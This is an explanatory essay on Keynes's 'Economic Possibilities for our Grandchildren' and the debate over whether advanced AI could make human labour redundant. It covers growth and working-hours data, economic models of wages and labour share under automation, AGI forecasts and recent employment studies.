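# Keynes's "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" in the debate over AI and work

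## What Keynes predicted in 1930 and what has happened since

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) is a short essay in which the British economist John Maynard Keynes asked how people would live a hundred years later, in 2030. He expected them to be four to eight times richer. He also thought that the "economic problem", the struggle to produce enough to live on, might be over or nearly over by then, and that three hours of work a day would be enough. People who write about advanced artificial intelligence have taken up the essay again because they are debating a version of his question, which is what happens to workers and their incomes if machines can do the work.

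Keynes first presented these ideas in 1928, when he spoke to Winchester College's Essay Society, Cambridge's Political Economy Club and a few other small audiences. He expanded his notes into a lecture for Madrid in June 1930. The *Nation and Athenaeum*, a London weekly, printed it in two instalments on 11 and 18 October, and Keynes reprinted it in *Essays in Persuasion* in 1931. He gave the first version before the Wall Street crash, but the printed version appeared during the slump, and Keynes begins it by telling readers that their pessimism is mistaken.

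### The argument

Keynes starts with four thousand years of very little. Between about 2000 BC and 1700, he argues, the average standard of living in the civilised parts of the world hardly moved, because people made few important inventions and failed to accumulate capital. Then both began to grow, and compound interest did the rest. His illustration is the treasure that Francis Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of it, and at 3¼ per cent a year, Keynes reckons, this would have become £4 billion by 1930, roughly the value of all Britain's foreign investments. (The exact sum after 350 years is nearer £2.9 billion, which does his point no harm.)

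He then applies the same reasoning to the future. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and he thinks it safe to say that technical efficiency is rising by more than 1 per cent a year. Efficiency growth of exactly 1 per cent would by itself raise output only 2.7 times, so the forecast also depends on each person having more capital to work with. Keynes predicts that living standards in "progressive countries" will be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years, but he does not show how he combined capital and efficiency growth to get this range.

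For living standards to rise fourfold in 100 years, they must grow by about 1.4 per cent a year, compounded. An eightfold rise requires about 2.1 per cent. Neither rate is extraordinary, but it was bold in 1930 to assume that nothing would interrupt growth for long.

Keynes thought growth was also causing pain through technological unemployment, which occurs when industry finds ways to save labour faster than it finds new uses for it. He thought that agriculture, mining and manufacturing might, within his readers' lifetimes, need only a quarter of the human effort they were using. But he called the resulting unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and argued that, in the long run, the same savings in labour meant humanity was solving its economic problem.

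Keynes argues that whether people can ever have enough depends on whether their needs are absolute or relative. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only because meeting them makes them feel superior to others. He concedes that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to reach a point, perhaps quite soon, where they had met their absolute needs and preferred to spend their energies on something other than getting richer.

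From this he concludes that within a century the economic problem may be solved, or at least be in sight of solution, if there are no important wars and no important increase in population. Later in the essay he adds two more conditions: a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and a sufficient rate of saving, which he expects to look after itself.

The rest of the essay is less cheerful than its reputation. Keynes thought evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle to subsist, and he looked on the loss of that purpose "with dread". He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever and ever, and he doubted that many people could bear it. The idle rich of his day already had the leisure that everyone else would have later, and he thought most of them had failed disastrously to handle it. Humanity's real and permanent problem would be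 how to use its freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

### Two misreadings

Most people know the essay for predicting that the working week would fall to 15 hours by 2030, which is how Spencer (2023) describes it in *Marx, Keynes and the future of working time*. According to The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?*, people generally misquote Keynes's prediction, and the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the inventor Buckminster Fuller made similar forecasts.

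Keynes brings up the fifteen-hour week while discussing idleness. He expects that "for many ages to come" everybody will need some work to be contented, because "the old Adam", the inherited habit of toil, is so strong. People will therefore share the remaining work as widely as they can. He suggests that working three hours a day, or fifteen a week, could postpone for a long time "the problem", by which he means having nothing to do.

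Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, also concludes, from the wording, that Keynes described a gradual process and did not forecast a fifteen-hour norm by 2030. That seems right, though a defender of Keynes can take the point too far. The passage is in the half of the essay that supposes everyone will be eight times better off in a hundred years, and Keynes plainly expected much shorter hours by then. It is fair to judge his prediction against the record of working time, but not to hold him to exactly fifteen hours.

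Keynes thought the need for labour would shrink, and that this would stop being a misfortune once people had enough and shared the remaining work. The other misreading is that by "technological unemployment" he meant permanent mass joblessness, a meaning the phrase often has now. He also did not promise that new industries would take everyone back at the old hours, so his essay supports neither predictions that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment nor predictions that it will create endless new jobs.

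### Output since 1930

Keynes's forecast of rising wealth has held up very well. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026), an essay on a personal blog, puts US output per person in 2024 at 7.8 times its 1930 level. Dividing the output index in the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* (2026) by the population figure in its *Population* (2026) gives the same multiple for 2024 and 7.9 for 2025. The series for gross national product per person in DBnomics' *Selected Per Capita Product and Income Series in Current and Chained Dollars* (2025) gives 7.7 for 2024. Real disposable income, arguably closer to what Keynes meant by a standard of life, rose slightly less, by a factor of 7.2.

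Starting from 1930 makes the growth look somewhat larger, because American output per person fell by more than 9 per cent between 1929 and 1930. Counting from 1929, the multiple for 2025 is 7.1, which is still near the top of Keynes's range. Output per person has kept growing since, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.8 per cent higher than a year before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026). Measured from 1930, the United States is about to pass an eightfold increase, a few years before 2030.

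Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries but still reached the four-to-eightfold increase Keynes predicted. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that real output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, and real consumption per person 4.7 times. Bibow writes that people in Western Europe and America together are "more than four to eight times richer" than in 1930. That wording is loose, since the United States has only just approached eight times, but people are clearly richer.

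All this happened even though neither of Keynes's conditions held, so growth was more resilient than he assumed. The Second World War followed, and the US population grew from 123 million in 1930 to 342 million in 2025.

### Hours since 1930

Working hours have fallen but remain far above the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted. Crafts finds that men in Britain worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. A fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year, so a little under two-fifths of the reduction had happened after eighty years. The decline had also slowed, with hours falling only about 10 per cent over the last thirty of those years.

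Crafts reports that American men aged 25 to 54 did 44.7 hours of paid work a week in 1930, and women 10.1. By 1970 men did 40.1 hours and women 15.7, so the combined total for one man and one woman rose from 54.8 hours to 55.8. Keynes seems to have had only men's jobs in mind, and he did not foresee how many married women would take paid work.

JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from Japan's labour research institute, gives more recent figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The figures cover men and women, both full-time and part-time. The last column shows average weekly hours, which is the yearly total divided by 52.

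| Hours per worker | 1995 | 2024 | Change | Per week, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1,796 | −5% | 34.5 |
| Britain | 1,586 | 1,512 | −5% | 29.1 |
| Germany | 1,529 | 1,331 | −13% | 25.6 |
| Fifteen-hour week | | 780 | | 15.0 |

The OECD compiles these series to follow each country over time, and JILPT warns against comparing levels between countries, so the gap between Germany and the United States is only approximate. The trend within Germany is clearer. Our World in Data, drawing on work by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, puts German hours above 3,000 a year in the late nineteenth century and below 1,500 in the 2010s, a fall of nearly 60 per cent. Germany has come closest of the three countries to the working week Keynes described, but its week is still more than ten hours longer.

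Stella calculates that an hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times what it did in 1973, so sixteen hours produce as much as forty did then. Yet business hours per head of population were 10 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1973.

In *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate that working hours fall by about 0.15 per cent when output per hour rises by 1 per cent. Between 1800 and 2025 hourly productivity rose roughly 24-fold worldwide. On their estimate this goes with a fall in hours of 35 to 40 per cent, so that output per person rose about 15-fold and people took the rest of the gain as time. At the same ratio, productivity would have to rise more than two thousandfold to cut the hours of the British men of 1931 from 2,500 to 780. Andreescu and colleagues warn against using the ratio mechanically, since cuts in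 hours have also depended on unions and legislation, but it gives some idea of how far Keynes was from the historical pattern.

One calculation by Crafts supports Keynes's prediction by including retirement, which figures for yearly working hours leave out. Crafts estimates that a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. Over his whole life, his expected time outside paid work and sleep rose by 58 per cent between those dates. Crafts calculates that Keynes might have predicted a rise of 53 per cent, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw. This benchmark is Crafts's own, however, and part of the extra time went on housework. Leisure itself rose by about 42 per cent, compared with the 56.5 per cent that Keynes might have expected.

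### How people would be paid

Keynes supposes that "we are all of us, on the average, eight times better off", but he does not say how that wealth would be divided or how people whose labour nobody needs would be paid. He expects that once accumulating wealth matters less, society will be free to discard the customs and practices that govern how wealth is distributed, however useful they were in building up capital. He also thinks it will remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it has stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. But he proposes no tax, dividend or ownership scheme that would put either idea into practice.

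Keynes could get away with this because people in his future still have jobs, though with short hours. Whether the gains reach them through wages depends on the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital or land. According to Stella, pay for work made up 66 per cent of what Americans received in 2023 for producing what US households buy.

If the labour share was two-thirds in 1930 and stays there while output per person rises eightfold, average earnings also rise eightfold without any new institution. This holds even if the working week shrinks from 48 hours to 15, because hourly pay rises about 25-fold. If the labour share instead falls to a tenth, average earnings end up only about a fifth higher than in 1930, despite the same eightfold rise in output, and whoever owns the machines gets nearly all of the gain.

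For most of the century since Keynes wrote, that second case was a curiosity. It would become a practical question with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. The same is true of full automation, meaning an economy in which machines can do all economically valuable work, so that production no longer requires human labour. Both definitions leave open whether anyone would still pay people to work.

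Writers on AI have given three main answers. Some argue that human labour could lose most of its value, which would make technological unemployment permanent. Others expect paid work to continue even if machines can do everything. A third group argues that people will need income from a source other than work. This could be a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test, or a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of assets whose returns go to citizens or the state.

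## The case that AI could make technological unemployment permanent

Keynes expected people to share out a shrinking amount of work while they grew richer. This helps them only if the remaining work still pays. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022), a Brookings Institution working paper, describes how it might stop paying and sets out three increasingly drastic concerns.

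### From lower wages to redundant labour

The first concern is that technological progress could lower wages. Since the Industrial Revolution, wages and output have grown at about the same rate. But a new technology can raise wages more slowly than output, which reduces the labour share, or reduce what employers are willing to pay for labour even while output rises. Korinek and Juelfs think this last outcome has already happened to some less educated American workers, whose real wages have fallen in recent decades. They cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who attribute most of the decline to automation.

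The second concern is that machines could replace any kind of labour. Suppose an economy produces F(ℓ, m) with ℓ units of labour and m machines. Korinek and Juelfs's condition is that, for any ℓ, adding some number of machines Δm gives F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m), meaning that the economy can produce at least as much with nobody working. Δm can be any size, so the condition could hold while people were still far cheaper than the machines.

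The third concern is that workers would lose that protection. Once a machine can do a job, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, so the wage falls as the machine gets cheaper. Korinek and Juelfs call labour "economically redundant" when machines can do everything for less than it costs to keep a worker alive.

They give an example in which replacing one unit of labour in its most expensive use initially costs $1bn, subsistence costs $1,000, and machine costs halve every two years. The machine's cost has to fall by a factor of a million to reach subsistence, which takes about twenty halvings, or forty years. A worker earning $60,000 would already cost more than the machine after about 28 years, and over the next twelve the ceiling on that worker's pay would drop to $1,000. If machine costs halved every year instead, the process would take twenty years.

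Labour could also become redundant in a weaker sense, even if machines could not do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs a worker to switch on the machines every morning. That worker is essential, but if everyone else competes for the job, the wage can still fall below subsistence.

### The fixed-amount-of-work objection

Economists often answer predictions of mass unemployment by pointing to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Korinek and Juelfs agree that it is a fallacy, because when automation displaces workers, wages fall until employers find it worthwhile to create new jobs. But they worry that wages might have to fall so far that jobs would not pay a living wage, even if firms kept inventing new ones.

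"Technological unemployment" means something different in Korinek and Juelfs's scenario than it did for Keynes. He was describing workers industry had not yet found a use for. In their scenario, employers can find a use for everyone, but only at wages too low to live on. People with enough non-labour income might then reasonably stop working, while people without it could not survive even if they worked.

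The historical record supports the optimists. Korinek and Juelfs themselves cite an estimate that 63.5 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But every earlier wave of automation left tasks that only people could do, and the second concern is that AI might leave none. Korinek and Juelfs add, much as Keynes did at the start of his essay, that living standards were stagnant for most people before the Industrial Revolution, so past trends can end.

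Another objection is that an economy without wages would have no customers. Korinek and Juelfs reply that people can spend income from capital, land or government transfers, and that firms can buy machines to make more machines. Such an economy could therefore function, but people might not want to live in it.

### How soon machines could do all the work

In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs wrote that AI was "clearly nowhere near" being able to perform all human work. They cited, among other forecasts, a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could replace humans by the early 2060s. Both the assessment and the forecast now seem out of date.

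Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That would fall short of full automation, which includes physical work.

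Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the probability of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4 per cent. Exact dates are hard to trust when forecasts change this quickly, but the forecast dates have moved earlier.

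Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from 27 November (Patel, 2026). He doubts that AI systems can make AI research enormously more productive when the supply of chips and data is roughly fixed. His date is still about two decades earlier than the survey's.

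Neither forecast shows whether labour would become redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense. Their second concern is whether a job can be automated, and their third also depends on what the machines cost.

### Where Keynes comes in

The working paper's bibliography includes a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, but nothing by Keynes. Korinek and Juelfs's slides for a webinar on the paper, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2023), do use the phrase "technological unemployment", in quotation marks, to describe what people fear.

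The explicit link to Keynes is in *The Non-existent Future of Work* (2023), an article in the *Milken Institute Review*. It opens with Keynes's passage on "the old Adam", omitting the sentence about the fifteen-hour week, and then describes three stages leading to the end of human labour. Its title and argument closely match the working paper's, but the copy reposted on a blog has no byline, so Korinek and Juelfs may not have chosen the quotation. The quotation is an odd fit, since Keynes's passage is about people wanting to work, while the article is about their labour no longer being needed.

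The two forecasts have no such link: neither the summary by Lifland and colleagues nor Patel's introduction mentions Keynes.

### Why growth could become explosive

In an ordinary economy, capital brings diminishing returns. A workshop with ten people gains a good deal from its tenth sewing machine and very little from its eleventh, because nobody is free to operate it. If the machines need no operators, the eleventh adds as much as the tenth. Owners can then reinvest the output in more machines, and the number of workers no longer limits growth.

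This is the basic argument for explosive growth, meaning growth many times faster than the few per cent a year of modern history. Output takes about 105 years to rise eightfold at 2 per cent a year, roughly the span of Keynes's prediction, but only eight years at 30 per cent.

Automated research could speed up growth further. More output pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and the ideas make every machine more productive. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use a proof from Philip Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth under advanced AI to show that output becomes infinite in a finite time once automation has gone far enough in both production and research. The result also assumes that tasks can stand in for one another more easily than they do in the paper's main model. No real economy could produce infinite output, so something missing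 from the equations would have to prevent it. The paper's bibliography doesn't include Keynes either.

The main objection to explosive growth is that some input that machines cannot multiply would become a bottleneck. Korinek and Suh test this by adding to their model a fixed input, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. Growth in capital then gradually stops. Wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

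So whether a bottleneck helps workers depends on which input is scarce. If it is human work, employers have to pay more for it as the rest of the economy expands. If it is minerals or land, workers compete with machines for it and lose.

### What happens to wages

The labour share can fall without wages falling. In the simplest version of Korinek and Suh's model, output under full automation is A(K + L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is what one unit of either produces. With one unit of each, output is 2A, the wage is A and the labour share is 50 per cent. If capital grows to 99 units, output rises fiftyfold to 100A and the labour share falls to 1 per cent. The wage is still A, so workers are no poorer than before but have gained nothing from the growth.

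Pay could still fall sharply before that point. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Automation starts with the tasks that need the least. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage in one holds back the rest, and people earn a premium while the tasks left to them are in short supply. Automation raises output, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep labour scarce.

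The premium disappears when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L). With ten units of capital to one of labour, that fraction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In one example with these quantities and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise steeply until about 80 per cent of tasks are automated. At about 83 per cent they start to fall, eventually by roughly 85 per cent, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

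Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. They took the dates for the two AGI scenarios from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year and never reaches zero | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
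| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Their parameters imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds in the collapse, from about 1.4 units to 0.5. Output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year, enough to rise eightfold in about twelve and a half years. The growth rate follows directly from the assumptions. A unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Subtracting 0.10 for depreciation and 0.04 for people's impatience from 0.5, then dividing by 2 for their reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 0.18. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

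The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If people can do only a limited range of tasks and machines come to do all of them, wages in this model collapse no matter how much people save.

If some tasks always remain for people, the effect on wages depends on how fast the others are automated. With the same parameters, faster automation raises wage growth until the share of tasks left to people is shrinking by 9 per cent a year. Beyond that rate, wage growth slows, and above 18 per cent a year wages eventually collapse, because capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep labour scarce.

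### A more hopeful result for wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages but reaches the same conclusion about the labour share. He never names Keynes, and he uses "the economic problem" in its ordinary sense of how to allocate scarce resources.

Restrepo treats AGI as a way to turn computing power, which is finite but keeps growing, into any kind of useful work. Growth would stall without what he calls bottleneck work, such as producing energy, but could continue without supplementary work, such as arts and hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

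People still earn wages in this economy because their work saves computing power that has other uses. But an employer will never pay a worker more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income approaches zero as computing power grows.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Suppose some workers withdrew to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. They could earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much to stay. The proof covers workers as a group, so particular occupations can still lose badly. If better algorithms set the pace of automation, pay in an occupation drops suddenly once machines can do its last remaining task, whereas if computing power sets the pace, pay adjusts gradually.

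The proof also assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs, whereas workers in Korinek and Suh's model need capital as well as skill. Once capital can produce without workers, its rental price rises, from about 0.16 to 0.5 under the model's parameters. Workers who withdrew to the old economy would have to pay the new price for their equipment, so they could not earn their old wages. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production needs other finite resources, but he expects AGI to make resources such as energy and land less scarce.

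His figures suggest that the labour share might take a long time to vanish, even after somebody builds AGI. He uses estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, or roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ for eight billion people. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹, based on an estimate from 2023. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 23 years just to equal the brains. Machines may need much less computation than a brain to do the same job, which would shorten the wait.

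### Labour share and the rentier

Labour still receives about two-thirds of income in the United States on Stella's measure, and Korinek and Suh start their simulations from the same share. But Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that the labour share had been falling in most countries for decades. Wages can still rise during a gradual fall like this, and the fall began long before anyone had AI that could replace workers across the economy.

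Keynes expected the losers to be the owners of capital. In chapter 24 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he argued that they earn interest because capital is scarce, and that nothing makes it permanently scarce the way land may be. He thought a country could accumulate enough capital within a generation or two to bring the return down to little more than the cost of wear, risk and management. He called this the "euthanasia of the rentier", a rentier being someone who lives on income from assets they own.

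Keynes hoped that capital would become abundant, and he predicted that its return would then fall. That prediction depends on diminishing returns to capital, which full automation would remove. If output is A(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, each unit of capital earns its owner A whether there is one unit or 99. Capital still becomes abundant, but its return does not fall, because each new machine also supplies the labour needed to use it. Labour is no longer scarce, and rentiers end up with nearly all the income.

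## The case that paid work will continue

Even if machines could do everything, the people who own them might still pay other people to work. Some writers expect this because human wants keep growing, others because customers will want certain things from a human. Still others say that if there is less work, everyone can share it by working less. All of them can also point out that most people still have their jobs four years after ChatGPT launched.

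### Employment since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They sort occupations into five groups by how far language models could automate their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group.

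Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people; separations did not rise. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) similarly reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because unemployed people take longer to find a job.

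Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, but AI may not be the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points and is barely distinguishable from zero. Either something other than AI is hurting graduate jobs, or AI's harm is concentrated in those jobs. Employment in the two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

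*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses a different source, the US government's monthly household survey. It finds that unemployment among recent graduates was no higher in June, July and August 2026 than in earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but do not qualify as unemployed raises the rate by nearly two percentage points but does not change the result.

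These findings are compatible, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from an exposed occupation in the payroll data but counts as employed in the survey. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell only about 2 per cent.

Studies of the whole labour market find even less effect from AI on jobs. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a study by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

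This evidence cannot settle whether paid work would survive full automation. The studies cover an economy in which people still do most tasks, and in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise through much of the transition to full automation before they collapse. Weak hiring of young people doesn't reliably predict a collapse either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, and that employment has held up better where people use it mainly as an aid. Under full automation, human workers would need some advantage other than being able to do what machines cannot.

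### Unlimited wants

OpenAI's Sam Altman argued at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on 22 July 2025 that people's growing wants would keep creating work. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and new ones to replace them, as has happened through most of history. Altman said people "seem to want unlimited stuff" and also want to be creative and useful. He joked that he was still waiting for the industrial revolution to deliver the four-hour week and the days at the beach.

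Altman did not mention Keynes in these remarks. Lichtenberg suggested in *Fortune* that Altman was alluding to Keynes's predictions, and added that the panel never discussed the fifteen-hour week.

Keynes had already allowed that relative needs might be insatiable, which is part of Altman's point. His forecast required only that absolute needs be met. If people spend their growing incomes on outdoing each other, Keynes underestimated how much they would care about doing so, but his account of needs still holds.

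A harder problem for Keynes is that some needs fit neither of his definitions. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, gives the example of the telephone. Nearly half of American households had one by 1930, and the rest could manage without. Today a person with no phone is cut off from the way everyone else communicates. Cars similarly became necessities once cities had grown up around them. People would need a phone much less if nobody else had one, but they don't need it to feel superior. Growth can create needs like this as well as satisfy them, so the point at which people have enough may keep moving away.

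But unlimited wants do not guarantee anyone a job, because customers will buy from a machine's owner if the machine can produce what they want for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. Korinek and Juelfs cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to farm horses, which tractors first made less important and then replaced. People went on wanting more food, but farmers no longer needed horses to produce it. For Altman's argument to work, people must want things that only other people can provide.

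### Services people want from people

Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that go to people simply because they are human "nostalgic jobs". Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs can survive only under three conditions:

- Customers must be able to tell a human from a machine. A robot priest could make deliberate small mistakes to hide what it was.
- They must still prefer the human when the machine is as good or better. Korinek and Juelfs think it might come to seem brutish to insist on a human judge who is more biased than the artificial one.
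- People must have enough income, from work or capital, to pay for human services.

Even then, there must be enough of these jobs to keep wages above subsistence.

The income condition also raises the question of who the customers would be. If a few people own the machines, human service may mean serving them. The economist James Meade imagined this in 1965, in a passage that Friedman quotes. Automated industries would need few workers, wages would fall, and everyone else would become "butlers, footmen, kitchen maids, and other hangers-on". Friedman's modern equivalents are gardeners, swimming pool attendants, personal trainers and home nurses. Meade called this a "hideous outlook", even though everybody might have a job.

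The economist Philip Trammell examines the more hopeful possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He starts with a consumer whose utility is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L the quantity of human services. Human services can add at most 1 to this person's utility, while machine goods can add up to 10. Yet labour can end up with nearly all the income, because prices depend on the value of one more unit, and one more machine good is worth very little once people have plenty. If L stays at 1, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10.

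Trammell nevertheless thinks that the labour share will probably approach zero. One reason is that land, natural beaches and historical artefacts would be scarce too, not just human services. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent. People may also never get enough of some things that machines could provide, such as extra years of life. And rich people can compete for status over who owns the most capital instead of by employing others.

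Another reason is that watching a play takes an evening, and the better the alternatives, the more people give up by going. Trammell says he would pay not to watch most films. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down the human version even if it were free.

His main reason is that the formula holds the list of machine goods fixed, whereas inventors keep adding to it. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, although the company controls its supply. Rivals drew buyers away by inventing other drinks people liked, without having to copy Coke. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, since people can want only so many horses and yurts, but people later invented cars and smartphones.

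The argument about time seems weaker for judges and lawmakers than for performers. People do not choose judges for entertainment, and they may want a human to hold the office however good the alternative is, but a society needs few judges. Trammell grants that no invention may ever replace watching Lionel Messi play football, though if only a few stars kept their incomes, the share going to everyone else could still shrink.

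There could still be plenty of paid work even if labour's share of income were tiny. Trammell says that in the simplest models, wages rise once machines can do everything, because people still gain by trading with the machines, though he also thinks wages could fall to zero.

### Sharing out the hours

In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, the economist Baker (2026) argues that a large jump in productivity need not eliminate jobs, because countries can shorten the working year. He starts with 150 million Americans working 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in all. If AI raised productivity by a third, he writes, they could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker. That would allow a 30-hour week with 12 weeks of paid holiday.

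Baker's arithmetic is wrong. A gain of a third would cut the total to about 203 billion hours, or 1,350 each, and reaching 1,200 would require a gain of a half. But Germans now work about 1,350 hours a year, so the correction barely weakens his argument.

Pay is a bigger problem, because someone whose hours fall by a third keeps the same income only if hourly pay rises by half. That would happen if wages rose with productivity. If wages instead fell with the price of machines, people working shorter hours would be sharing a shrinking wage bill among the same number of workers. Cutting hours can raise wages by making labour scarcer, but not in Korinek and Suh's simplest model of full automation, where the wage stays the same however little people work.

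Korinek and Juelfs also give a reason not to share work evenly. They imagine a planner who gives equal weight to everyone's welfare and, at first, ignores any enjoyment people get from work. The planner gives everyone the same consumption but assigns more work to more productive people. As the economy gets richer, the least productive people stop working first, because their leisure is worth as much as anyone else's and their work produces less. Keynes, by contrast, wanted to spread the work widely to keep people contented.

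### Why hours did not fall as far as Keynes expected

Baker blames business interests for blocking shorter hours in the United States, while Friedman puts more weight on inequality. The American working week stopped shrinking in the 1970s, at about the same time that most families' incomes nearly stopped growing. After inflation, median family income rose 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 0.3 per cent a year after that. The average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, fell from $21.23 in 1973 to $20.13 in 2013. Output per person kept rising, but most families did not get the income that Keynes expected them to exchange for leisure.

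Friedman's explanation fits the American timing better than some alternatives. One alternative is that work has become less unpleasant, but people were leaving farms and factories for offices long before the 1970s. Friedman's explanation fits Germany less well, because German hours kept falling even though, he says, inequality widened in practically all the countries Keynes had in mind.

It also assumes that people who earn more choose to work less, which is not always true. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a person divides one unit of time between work and leisure, and consumes what they earn plus any non-labour income. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from their paper. Utility is ln(c) + 1.5 ln(leisure), where c is consumption above any subsistence need, and the wage is what the person would earn by working the whole unit of time.

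| Wage | Non-labour income | Subsistence need | Fraction of time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 0 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.52 |
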